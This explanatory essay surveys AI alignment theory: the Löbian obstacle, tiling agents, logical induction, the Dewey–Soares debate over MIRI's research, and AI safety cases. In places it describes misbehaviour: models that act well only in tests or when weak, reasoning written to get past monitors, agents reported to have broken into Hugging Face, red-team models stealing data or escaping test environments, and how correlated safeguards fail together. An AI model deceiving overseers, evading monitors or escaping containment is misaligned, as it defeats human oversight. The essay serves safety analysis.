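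Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an engineer who has no idea whether his airplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but who promises that the design is very safe. This sounds absurd, yet they find it hard to see what other guarantee anyone could give for a system whose actions cannot be foreseen. The promise is useful only if people can tell a trustworthy assurance from wishful thinking, such as an alchemist's confidence in the philosopher's stone. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that we cannot check for safe behaviour in every situation, and that "we must verify what the system is trying to do".

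This was much easier for Deep Blue than it would be for a trained network, because the rules of chess define winning exactly and the programmers wrote the code that compares scores and picks a move.

### Vinge's principle

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, stressed how hard it would be for people to predict the behaviour of machines smarter than themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff later gave the name "Vinge's principle" to the general principle that a reasoner cannot foresee every action of a system smarter than itself, so it must judge that system more abstractly.

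Soares and Fallenstein argue that a parent, an AI system that builds a successor, cannot check all of a smarter successor's actions in advance. If the parent could work out what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would by definition not be smarter in any way.

The principle rules out only complete foresight. A weak player can often predict that Deep Blue will recapture a queen. People may also be able to check an action once the successor has proposed it, just as a small program can check a proof it could never have found. To do so, they need a test for good actions and time to apply it. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general. Existing verification methods could ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but a general that has to run an entire war has far more room for strategies nobody expected.

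Soares and Fallenstein think that people may well build a generally intelligent system that goes on to improve itself or to build something smarter. The safety of the final system would then depend on how well the first one judged its successors, and the judgement might have to be right many times in a row. Yudkowsky's post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* gives this as the reason for wanting something like proof. He does not want each self-modification to add a significant independent chance of catastrophe. If each one carried a 1% chance, the total over 100 modifications would be

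1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

If each chance were one in a million, the total would be only about 0.01%. People already use formal logic when they want very high reliability, as in autopilot software, so Soares and Fallenstein consider it a good place to start.

A parent that reasons by proof can still follow Vinge's principle. *Vingean reflection* says that the parent should mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, phrases such as "for every action". The parent tries to prove that every action the successor takes will be safe, without listing the actions. The proof about Nim likewise covers every move without listing the moves.

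### The Löbian obstacle

Let T be a formal proof system, consisting of axioms and rules of deduction. T must include basic arithmetic, which is enough to express statements about programs and proofs. Let φ be any statement in T's language. "T proves φ" means that φ can be derived from T's axioms using T's rules. This is itself a statement about proofs, so it can be expressed in T's language, and logicians write it as □φ.

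Suppose that a parent running a chemical plant takes an action only if T proves the action safe. It wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. As a concrete case, let φ be the statement "with valve 7 open, the tank stays below 300 degrees". The parent has never studied valve 7. It would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will open valve 7 only if T proves φ.
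2. If T proves φ, then φ is true.
3. So if the successor opens valve 7, the tank will stay below 300 degrees.

The parent can confirm the first line by reading the successor's program. The second line, □φ → φ, is the problem, because the parent accepts only what T proves, so T itself has to prove this line. For the parent to approve the successor in general, T has to prove the corresponding line for every valve and every other action.

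By Löb's theorem, which also trapped the agent choosing between $5 and $10, T cannot do this:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with "φ is false" added as an axiom. T′ proves that T does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true. T′ also proves that if T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T cannot produce a contradiction. T′ therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T produces a contradiction, T proves φ.

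If T proves φ, then T also proves the second line, but only because it already proves that valve 7 is safe. To rely on such proofs, the parent would have to check the successor's possible actions one at a time, which Vinge's principle rules out. Now suppose that opening the valve would overheat the tank, and that T proves only true statements. Then T does not prove φ, so the successor will never open the valve and the second line is true, but T cannot prove that line. A parent reasoning in T therefore cannot exclude the possibility that its successor will find a proof that a dangerous valve is safe.

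This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the original agent. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show that an agent in their model can be unable to justify even obviously safe changes to itself.

If the parent took the second line as an axiom for every φ, then by Löb's theorem its system would prove every φ, including "0 = 1" and the safety of every valve, so the parent would approve anything.

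Some less drastic ways of letting an agent trust itself lead to what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. Each morning it can press the button or leave the job to its future self, which will act only if it has proved that the button will get pressed. The agent trusts that proof, so it concludes that the job will get done and puts it off. The same reasoning works every morning, so the agent never presses the button.

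### Chains of proof systems

A parent can approve a successor if the successor uses a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be an ordinary proof system, and let T₁ be T₀ with an extra axiom for every sentence φ, "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". Let T₂ be T₁ with the corresponding axioms about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the axioms added at each step assert the soundness of the previous system, not of the new one.

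A parent that uses T₁₀ can approve a child that uses T₉, which can approve a grandchild that uses T₈. The eleventh generation uses T₀ and cannot approve any successor that also relies on T₀. Starting at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ only postpones this. Logicians can continue the numbering past all the whole numbers, but any descending sequence still reaches T₀ after finitely many steps. The scheme is adequate for a fixed number of upgrades, but it is a strange plan for open-ended improvement because each generation has to rely on a weaker theory than its parent did.

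Researchers at MIRI therefore looked for chains without an end. One construction from 2013 uses systems U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on. Logicians can number all possible proofs, and each Uₙ contains the axioms

if none of the first n proofs shows a contradiction in set theory, and Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ

A computer could in principle check the condition for any particular n. As far as anyone knows, the condition always holds, so each system trusts the next and the chain of trust never ends. But every system in the chain also proves that set theory contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes. An agent with this belief expects the chain to stop at some generation, and it can leave the button for that generation to press.

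Fallenstein found another endless chain in the same year. All the theorems of its systems are true, and each system proves that the next is consistent. Consistency is a weaker guarantee than the one sought, but it is enough for some purposes. For example, if a simulated tank does not stay below 300 degrees at every step, however long the simulation runs, a finite calculation shows the step at which it fails. A system that proved the tank always stays below 300 degrees would then contradict itself, so a consistent system cannot prove this when it is false. A parent can therefore rely on a consistent successor's proofs that nothing bad will ever happen in such a simulation. It can't rely in the same way on a proof that something good will eventually happen, because no finite calculation refutes a false claim of that kind.

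### Trust with probabilities

Practical AI systems do not choose their actions by searching for proofs in T. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his post that the logic in his paper with Herreshoff is a poor fit for almost anything outside a computer chip. They used it because logicians already had good tools for studying how such a system reasons about itself.

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). This is a serious reason to doubt that the obstacle matters in practice. Soares and Fallenstein replied in their agenda that many of the same obstacles carried over directly into early probabilistic logics. Both points can be true, because particular probabilistic systems can still have similar trouble with statements about themselves even if the theorem fails in general. Finding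 out how much of the trouble remains requires a good theory of probability for a reasoner that has not had time to work everything out.

Such a reasoner faces logical uncertainty, as a chess program does when it has the rules but hasn't worked out which side wins. One possible ideal is a probability distribution over all the complete and consistent sets of answers to mathematical questions. A limited reasoner can't tell which sets are consistent, but it could keep each set until it finds a contradiction in it. It would also need a starting probability for each set. Soares and Fallenstein report that Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable starting distribution, and that Will Sawin and Abram Demski then showed that no computer can approximate it.

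Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, instead starts from a standard based on betting. Suppose a reasoner gives φ a 60% chance of being true and a 60% chance of being false. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if φ is false. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets takes $1.20 and pays out exactly $1. The usual argument for the laws of probability is that a reasoner who obeys them never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose.

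Requiring that a reasoner be impossible to exploit is too demanding for mathematics, because a bookmaker who has calculated the trillionth digit of π can take money from anyone who has not. Demski and colleagues explain that logical induction requires only that the reasoner not be easy to exploit. The reasoner is treated as a market that sets a price each day for each mathematical claim, and the price is the reasoner's probability for that claim. Traders follow strategies that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

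For example, about one digit of π in ten seems to be a 7. If tickets on digits that nobody had calculated yet stayed at 20 cents, a trader could get rich by selling them. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents long before anyone calculates those digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors learn to trust their own later judgement. Write Pₙ(φ) for the price of φ on day n, and let m be a later day. Roughly, their result is that

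Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p, with an error that shrinks to zero as n grows

For valve 7 and p = 95%, this means that if the reasoner supposes today that it will assign φ a probability above 95% next month, it should now consider φ at least about 95% likely. It doesn't have to know what it will conclude or why. This is a probabilistic counterpart of the line that T could not prove. A logical inductor also becomes confident that T has no proof of a contradiction below a certain length, and that length grows over time, although it never gets a proof that T is consistent.

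The result describes only what happens in the long run, and Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The known algorithm needs far too much computation for practical use. The reasoner also learns to trust the same method running for longer, whereas a parent may have to judge a successor with a new design. The parent must also be able to trust the successor's decisions, and the result covers only beliefs.

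### Tiling results of 2025 and later

Demski and colleagues study that other half. They say that an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another moment if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that other agent. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent at earlier moments trusts itself at later ones, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

Some well-known ways of making decisions do not tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

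½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45

on average, and being one that refuses is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, though, paying is a pure loss, so a causal decision theorist refuses. Before the toss it would rather have been an agent that pays, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. An agent that uses updateless decision theory does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. It pays, and it has no such reason.

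Demski and colleagues first consider an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning a response to everything it might ever observe. They prove that if outcomes depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and is just as good. But this agent has already settled all its future actions, so it never has to trust a decision it cannot foresee.

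A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, so its choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and is told that it must choose again. It gets $10 if it picks green both times, $5 if it picks red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $3.50 on average and pressing green $3. It may therefore press red both times and get $5 instead of $10. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself, so any tiling theorem about it has to exclude cases like this.

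Their main theorem concerns this second kind of agent. The agent does not know which actions it will take later, only that its decision rule will select them, so the theorem is consistent with Vinge's principle. Under five assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that a modification changes the agent's response to only a single observation and cannot trigger further modifications. A real program rewrite would usually change much more.

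Another assumption is that the agent values its own future choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation" of Vinge's principle. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent's estimate to be too low by up to ε. The error does not grow during the proof, so no self-modification can look better than the alternatives by more than ε. The agent can end up trusting itself fully only if the error shrinks to zero for all possible modifications at once as it learns, and the theorem does not show that this happens.

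Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and say that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they can offer significant practical advice. The results apply equally to good and bad properties, so a proof that an agent's properties will last is reassuring only if people have already checked what those properties are.

### How much of the obstacle is left

A commenter on Demski's post *seeking collaborators* suggests a way to avoid much of the difficulty. The commenter thinks research on the Löbian obstacle matters for a system that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but would be more excited about designs with a "fixed meta level", where the learning algorithm stays the same while the system it trains becomes very capable. It might be easier to argue that such a system will have some desirable property, because the argument would not have to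 hold through a series of rewrites.

Keeping part of the system fixed seems a sensible way to narrow the problem, as long as the system cannot change that part or build a successor without it. People would then have to judge each new design themselves. They are not tied to a single proof system, so Löb's theorem does not stop them from trusting a machine that reasons in a proof system T. The theorem also does not stop a probabilistic reasoner from trusting its later self, as logical induction shows. The strict form of the obstacle therefore seems to result largely from demanding certainty from a fixed set of axioms.

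Vinge's principle is harder to avoid because it applies to people as well as machines and does not depend on formal logic. Demski and colleagues suggest that the question of when humans can justifiably trust an AI system's decisions may be more important than whether AI systems can trust their successors. To know when they can trust a system smarter than themselves, people need to verify some property which implies that any action the system might choose will have an acceptable result. Balance is such a property in Nim, but nobody has yet found one for a trained network.

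## Whether theory must come before the system

AI companies have not waited for such a property. They train networks that nobody fully understands, test them, and release the ones that seem good enough. Soares and Fallenstein held that making a smarter-than-human system safe requires certain theoretical insights first. Their claim concerns both the order of the work and the kind of theory that would help.

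### The case for theory first

In 2017 Daniel Dewey led the work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had funded MIRI despite strong reservations about its research. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down MIRI's case for highly reliable agent design. The version he found most compelling makes three assumptions:

- Some AI systems will become so capable that people can no longer intervene.
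- Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
- Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced system are likely to make it catastrophically misaligned.

If all three are true, people should start by working out such a description, assuming they can do so before they have the system to study.

If people can no longer intervene in an AI system, they have no second chance to make it safe. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, the independent researcher Alex Altair notes that other sciences advance through experiments, prototypes and better instruments. He thinks theory is unusually important for AI because people may get only one chance to build something safe.

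Developers of present systems get second chances. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI let some employees use a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Dewey had expected that if a lack of theory left people exposed to many unknown problems, some would probably show up in earlier, weaker systems, where researchers could learn from them. But he also thought some failures would appear only in very capable systems, such as one that behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to. The disagreement is therefore about how much early failures resemble late ones, which a record of early failures cannot settle.

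Soares replied to Dewey in the comments and reworded the assumption about minor mistakes to say that many mistakes which seem small early in the design process can make the resulting system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a decision made in the early 1970s about the programming language C, which marks the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing the length at the front. A program copies the text one character at a time until it reaches the zero. If the zero is missing, or the destination is too small, the program can keep going and overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. A stored length makes it easy to check first whether the text will fit. Soares pointed out that this decision was still a major source of security holes decades later.

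The example shows how expensive a small choice becomes once millions of programs depend on it. It is weaker evidence that theory would have helped. BCPL, an ancestor of C, stored the length of each string, so programmers already knew the alternative. They did not foresee a world in which strangers could send text to almost any computer.

### Theory that came early

MIRI uses historical examples to show that people can develop theory before it is needed. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic one. Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability a firm foundation after centuries of attempts to formalise uncertainty had ended in paradoxes, which led critics to call the subject a "theory of misfortune". Claude Shannon described how to program chess 46 years before Deep Blue.

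These cases show that early theory is possible, but not that it is necessary. Insurers were pricing policies long before Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933, and steam engines had pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines. The list is also selective. A critic commenting on a later post by Altair argued that people remember the mathematics that proved useful and forget the much larger amount that did not, and that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. Another commenter replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few successes like Turing's can make up for many failures. Both points seem right, and together they leave it very uncertain whether a theory of agents would succeed.

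That later post, Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), offers a better example. Nuclear physicists got the first chain reactions and explosions mostly right on the first try. Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After 100 generations, one fission has become

0.99^100 = 0.37 fissions if k = 0.99
1.01^100 = 2.7 fissions if k = 1.01

so a reaction dies out on one side of 1 and grows on the other. Before Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, it built a series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a reaction. The team measured the neutrons in them and calculated how large the real pile had to be.

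This supports one form of the theory-first view. Physicists used theory to decide what to measure in a safe experiment and how to extrapolate from it to a dangerous one. The case also supports the critics, because physicists had discovered fission in the laboratory only four years earlier and could not have worked out the necessary numbers by thought alone.

### Dewey's doubts

Dewey accepted much of MIRI's case. He agreed that AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory were unsatisfying as descriptions of good reasoning. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced system if they had no description of what it was doing that made them confident it was aligned. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of research would produce such a description.

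His main reason was the lack of precedent. Highly reliable agent design aims at complete axiomatic descriptions, his term for sets of axioms that fully describe some aspect of reasoning. He had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed.

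He also thought the properties of an ideal reasoner might not hold under the approximations needed to run it, though he acknowledged he had gathered no evidence on this. And the theory's concepts might not fit the system. A network that learns to predict its inputs could, in principle, be described as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, but that description could be correct and still be useless for working out how the network might fail.

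Few AI researchers supported the programme. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers, and the reviews suggested that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Dewey saw a reason to give this evidence less weight, because MIRI's decision theory also had few advocates among philosophers, although he was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy. He attributed the philosophers' lack of support to social dynamics and poor communication, but thought these explained less of the AI researchers' reaction, partly because the reviewers seemed to have understood the papers.

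Finally, Dewey thought it looked more promising to train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or that human judges approve. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people would endorse. The system could also learn to act cautiously and consult people in unfamiliar situations. Dewey drew on Paul Christiano, who argued that a system needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they would not approve of being killed. In Christiano's view, a system that starts with a roughly correct idea of what people want will ask them and avoid manipulating them, so it can correct its remaining mistakes.

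Dewey attached rough probabilities to these judgements:

| Claim | Dewey's probability in 2017 |
|---|---|
| The research will apply to advanced AI systems | about 25% |
| Other research, especially learning to reason from people, is more promising | about 75% |
| If the research matured and people did little other alignment work, it would significantly help them build aligned systems | about 20% |
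| The same, allowing for the other work that people will do | about 10% |

He thought 1% was too low an estimate of the chance that MIRI's views were closer to the truth than his own. Even at 10%, he was excited to support some of this research, because few others would fund it.

### Soares's reply

Soares agreed that Dewey's summary was decent but thought it overemphasized sudden disaster. If a design had a serious flaw, he expected that the system would most likely just not work, or that it might be so obviously misaligned that its developers could see they shouldn't deploy it. If a team that took safety seriously failed, he thought the most likely reasons were that it couldn't make its system capable enough, or that it clearly saw the system was misaligned but couldn't fix it in any reasonable time.

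On Soares's version, theory is valuable mainly because it would shorten the repair. The case for theory then depends on repair being slow without it, and no longer on most mistakes being fatal. Soares expected repair to be slow because developers would find it particularly hard to improvise, late in a project, a way to make sure that a system's thinking is directed at the right problems. With only an empirical understanding, they would have to make many key design decisions by guesswork and trial and error.

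He also gave unknown problems less weight than Dewey had. MIRI often had foreseeable failures in mind, but it did not choose each research topic to prevent a particular one. For example, it studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world will face it, and because people need a broad understanding of how such a system reasons to keep the system aimed at the intended goal.

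Dewey found this confusing and asked for examples of the foreseeable failures. The reply was that a system may push towards extreme solutions, have an objective that matches the intended one only while the system is weak, or benefit from misleading its programmers. The research was meant to help with all of these in a general way.

Soares thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching a tree of possibilities. He preferred Shannon, Turing and Bayes as precedents. Bayesian reasoning helps people justify methods in modern machine learning, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help similarly.

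The reply does not quite answer Dewey's point. Probability theory clearly helps people understand learning algorithms, but it had been in use for centuries. The question was whether a new theory of ideal agents would help people understand systems that nobody had built from it. Since then, the leading systems have been trained networks, as Dewey thought likely if advanced AI arrived soon. This supports his doubt about whether the research would apply.

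Dewey's preferred alternative has had difficulties too. Training a system to reason in ways that its judges approve was close to the centre of his proposal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score it in training, because the model might otherwise learn to write reasoning that gets past the people or programs monitoring it. This recommendation suggests that judges can approve a model's reasoning even when it isn't honest.

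### Four arguments that sound alike

Some of the dispute comes from disagreement about what the theory is for. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separated four arguments that supporters and critics had often treated as one.

| Argument | What the research would provide | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Knowledge of some topics that matter for safety, such as failures caused by flawed decision procedures | The same knowledge could make AI more capable sooner |
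| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about minds and agents, with or without an exact theory | Other research also reduces confusion, and inexact ideas may be too far from practice to help |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build a reliable agent from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory may not apply to practical systems |
| Prediction | A theory that predicts roughly how any agent will behave, including one that nobody understands | The same, with a much more demanding goal |

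The incidental utility argument is easy to defend but gives no reason to put theory first. According to each of the other arguments, this theoretical research is the most important kind, and people have no hope of aligning smarter-than-human systems without it.

According to Rice and Manheim, precise specification requires a theory that lets people understand at least one advanced system and predict satisfactorily how it will act, while prediction requires a theory that does this for all advanced systems. They found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, although some critics seemed to be attacking it. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, said he was working towards it.

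The distinction matters more now than in 2022. A theory for building one reliable agent from the ground up is useful only if somebody builds that agent, and companies have invested heavily in a different method. A theory that covers arbitrary systems would apply to the networks those companies train, but nobody has such a theory. That leaves deconfusion, whose supporters compare present AI development to planning a trip to the Moon without calculus or Newtonian physics.

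Rohin Shah objects to deconfusion because he thinks inexact theories do not support long chains of reasoning. People can use a rough theory directly, but errors accumulate when they build a second theory on it and then a machine on that. He expects MIRI's theories will always be inexact. Wei Dai thinks work on decision theory has helped people understand how AI could fail, but he stopped doing it partly because it might speed up AI more than it improved safety.

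### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

People can have good reason to trust something without a theory of why it works. The philosopher Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine regularly relies on treatments nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise moods for decades although how it works is still uncertain. London concluded that people should judge a medical AI system mainly by careful tests of its accuracy, and that insisting on an explanation could deprive patients of something that works.

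Medicine also shows how a good explanation can mislead. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often precede sudden death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. In a large trial in the late 1980s, patients who received two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who received a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, and doctors could not have predicted the extra deaths by reasoning from that mechanism.

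In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave a general account of such trust for computer simulations, which can involve far too many steps for a person to follow. Their computational reliabilism adapts an older theory of knowledge, according to which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. They named four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable: checks of the program against its mathematical model and against the world, checks that its results hold when its assumptions change, its record of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

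Whether this carries over to a smarter-than-human system depends on what happens when the process fails. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers a particular harm, the 3/n bound still allows a rate of up to 0.1%, or 1,000 cases among a million later patients. Doctors may then notice those cases and stop prescribing the drug. Aspirin had been on sale for about 80 years before researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children. Doctors could still stop giving it to children.

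If a single failure could be irreversible, the record before it contains only successes, whether or not the system is reliable. Testing is also more informative for drugs than for AI systems. A drug works the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial, but a system that recognises tests may behave differently during them. A new model may also differ from the last one much more than one batch of aspirin differs from another.

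People can gather the other evidence that Durán and Formanek list without having seen the worst failure. They can check a program against a model, vary its assumptions and consult experts. But in physics these checks draw on established theory, such as the equations a simulation is meant to solve. For a smarter-than-human system, the corresponding model would come from the first part of a formal understanding, which nobody has. Reliabilism therefore gives good support for trusting a medical system whose mistakes are survivable and frequent enough to count, but little for trusting a system whose first serious mistake people might not survive.

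### When the theory is too slow

MIRI came to doubt that the theory would arrive in time. In its January 2024 strategy update, it said the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It prioritized policy and public communication over research, and sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Later that year, its agent foundations team left to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results soon enough.

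The institute still thought people needed to understand such systems before building them, rather than rely on testing, and concluded that the building should wait. Altair had similarly come to think that an additional person would do more good by helping to slow AI down than by working on agent foundations, although he himself was best at theory. People who expect AI companies to keep building anyway can accept the same estimate of how long the theory will take, but conclude that they should work on methods that will be ready sooner.

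Work on the theory has continued. Vanessa Kosoy published a paper on predicting sequences in April 2026, which GreaterWrong includes in its list of posts on agent foundations. In 2025 Altair described his method as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. He tries to understand something in the real world, but he does so by reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems. He has never felt the need to run an experiment. Powerful agents do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to experiment on, and he thinks existing models do not display what he wants to understand. He compares his work to Turing's in 1936 and believes the answers follow from what people already know about agents, much as theorems follow from axioms. He does not extend this view to all of AI safety, and he welcomes experiments by researchers who study existing models.

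The critic who doubted the historical examples found this alarming. People are fairly intelligent agents, the critic argued, and anyone can easily question an existing AI model thousands of times. The critic asked why a theory of agency that explains nothing about either should be right about the first very powerful system. Another commenter compared the field to string theory, which physicists have trouble testing because it concerns extreme energies. Altair answered that he wants a theory of agency in general, not of ideal superintelligent systems, and wants it to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The commenter replied that reasoning about ideal systems was still the field's method, even if it was not the goal, and asked to see some predictions.

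Richard Ngo had pressed Yudkowsky on a similar point in 2021. Yudkowsky argued that it is a mistake to judge an abstraction by its bold predictions. He thought people should have asked Newton whether the planets moved as his equations required, rather than asking him to prove that calculus was powerful. Ngo replied that calculus was at least well defined, and that he asked for predictions because they help distinguish a clear concept from a suggestive metaphor.

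A theorem about agents can be proved without experiments, as the proof of the seL4 kernel was. But finding out whether a real system meets the theorem's definition of an agent requires studying real systems. The critic asked how far the models people want to align behave like agents, and reasoning about ideal agents won't answer that question.

### Safety cases

Developers who proceed without a complete theory can still be required to explain why they think a system is safe. One way to do this is with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Regulators and engineers in other dangerous industries already use safety cases. A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each, so that a reviewer can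 see which test result supports which step.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four kinds of argument that a developer could make about AI:

- The system is incapable of causing a catastrophe.
- It might be capable, but the safeguards around it would prevent one.
- It could get past the safeguards, but it will behave well anyway.
- Much more powerful systems are safe according to AI advisers that people have good reason to trust.

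The order roughly follows the growth of AI capability. Ordinary tests can support a claim that a model is unable to do serious harm, as long as the tests bring out the model's full ability. Once a model is able to do serious harm, the developer has to rely on a claim further down the list.

The UK AI Security Institute has helped write sketches of such arguments. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025) concerns an AI agent that works inside a company and might steal sensitive data. The developers do not assume that the agent is honest. A red team (people who play the attacker) builds a version of the model that tries to steal the data, and runs it in an imitation of the company's systems with the safeguards on. The argument depends on three claims: the red team's model steals data about as well as the real one could, the safeguards will work at least as well in real use, and the developers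 have extrapolated cautiously from the results.

This deals with a model that behaves well only in tests, because the team measures a model that attacks every time. If none of 1,000 attacks succeeds, the 3/n bound puts the success rate of similar attacks below 0.3%. The bound does not cover other kinds of attack. By Vinge's principle, people cannot be sure of thinking up every attack that a smarter system might choose, so the claim about the red team becomes harder to support as the model improves.

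OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In it, the company calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and receives rewards. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

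According to The Indian Express, the guidelines say developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, use models from the current run to try to break out of their own test environments, keep records that no one can alter, and monitor the agents live. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which the run may not continue. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that several senior managers should review each safety case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody responds to a serious alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the later use of a model.

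Using several safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 1% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, all three miss an action with probability

0.01³ = 0.000001

or one in a million. If the same trick defeats all three, the probability is still 1%. Tests of each safeguard on its own cannot distinguish these cases, so a safety case has to include an argument that the failures are mostly unrelated, or tests in which an attacker tries to get past all the safeguards at once.

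By 18 November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and then to public release. During training, the company relies heavily on containment because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It keeps frontier training runs off the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure that the September proposals would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put developers far ahead of existing practice.

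### How much understanding a safety case requires

A safety case provides a limited version of the first part of a formal understanding. The people who write it must specify the outcome they want to prevent, such as stolen data or an escape from a test environment, and the conditions in which the claim holds. This is far easier than specifying everything they want from a smarter-than-human system, but it leaves the larger problem unsolved, because a system could avoid every listed harm and still pursue the wrong goal.

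For the second part, a safety case explains why the system and its safeguards together should avoid those outcomes. An argument from inability or containment can do this while treating the network as a black box. Such an argument is mostly about the monitors, barriers and people, and does not explain why the network itself should solve the intended problem.

Developers also can't extrapolate from safe tests to more dangerous systems as reliably as Fermi could. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones, a sensible precaution that resembles Fermi's work with small piles of uranium and graphite. But no one has found a quantity like k that developers could measure in a small run and use to calculate when a larger one will become dangerous.

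Arguments that a capable system will behave well depend more directly on theory. In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, about an AI agent that does research and might sabotage it. The developers train the agent by having AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. The safety case must then establish that the agent has become good at these debates, that being good at them implies being mostly honest, that the agent will stay honest in use, and that the company can tolerate occasional errors. Tests can show that the agent wins debates, but not that winning implies honesty when the answers are too difficult for people to check, so that step needs a theoretical argument about what the training rewards and what it can produce.
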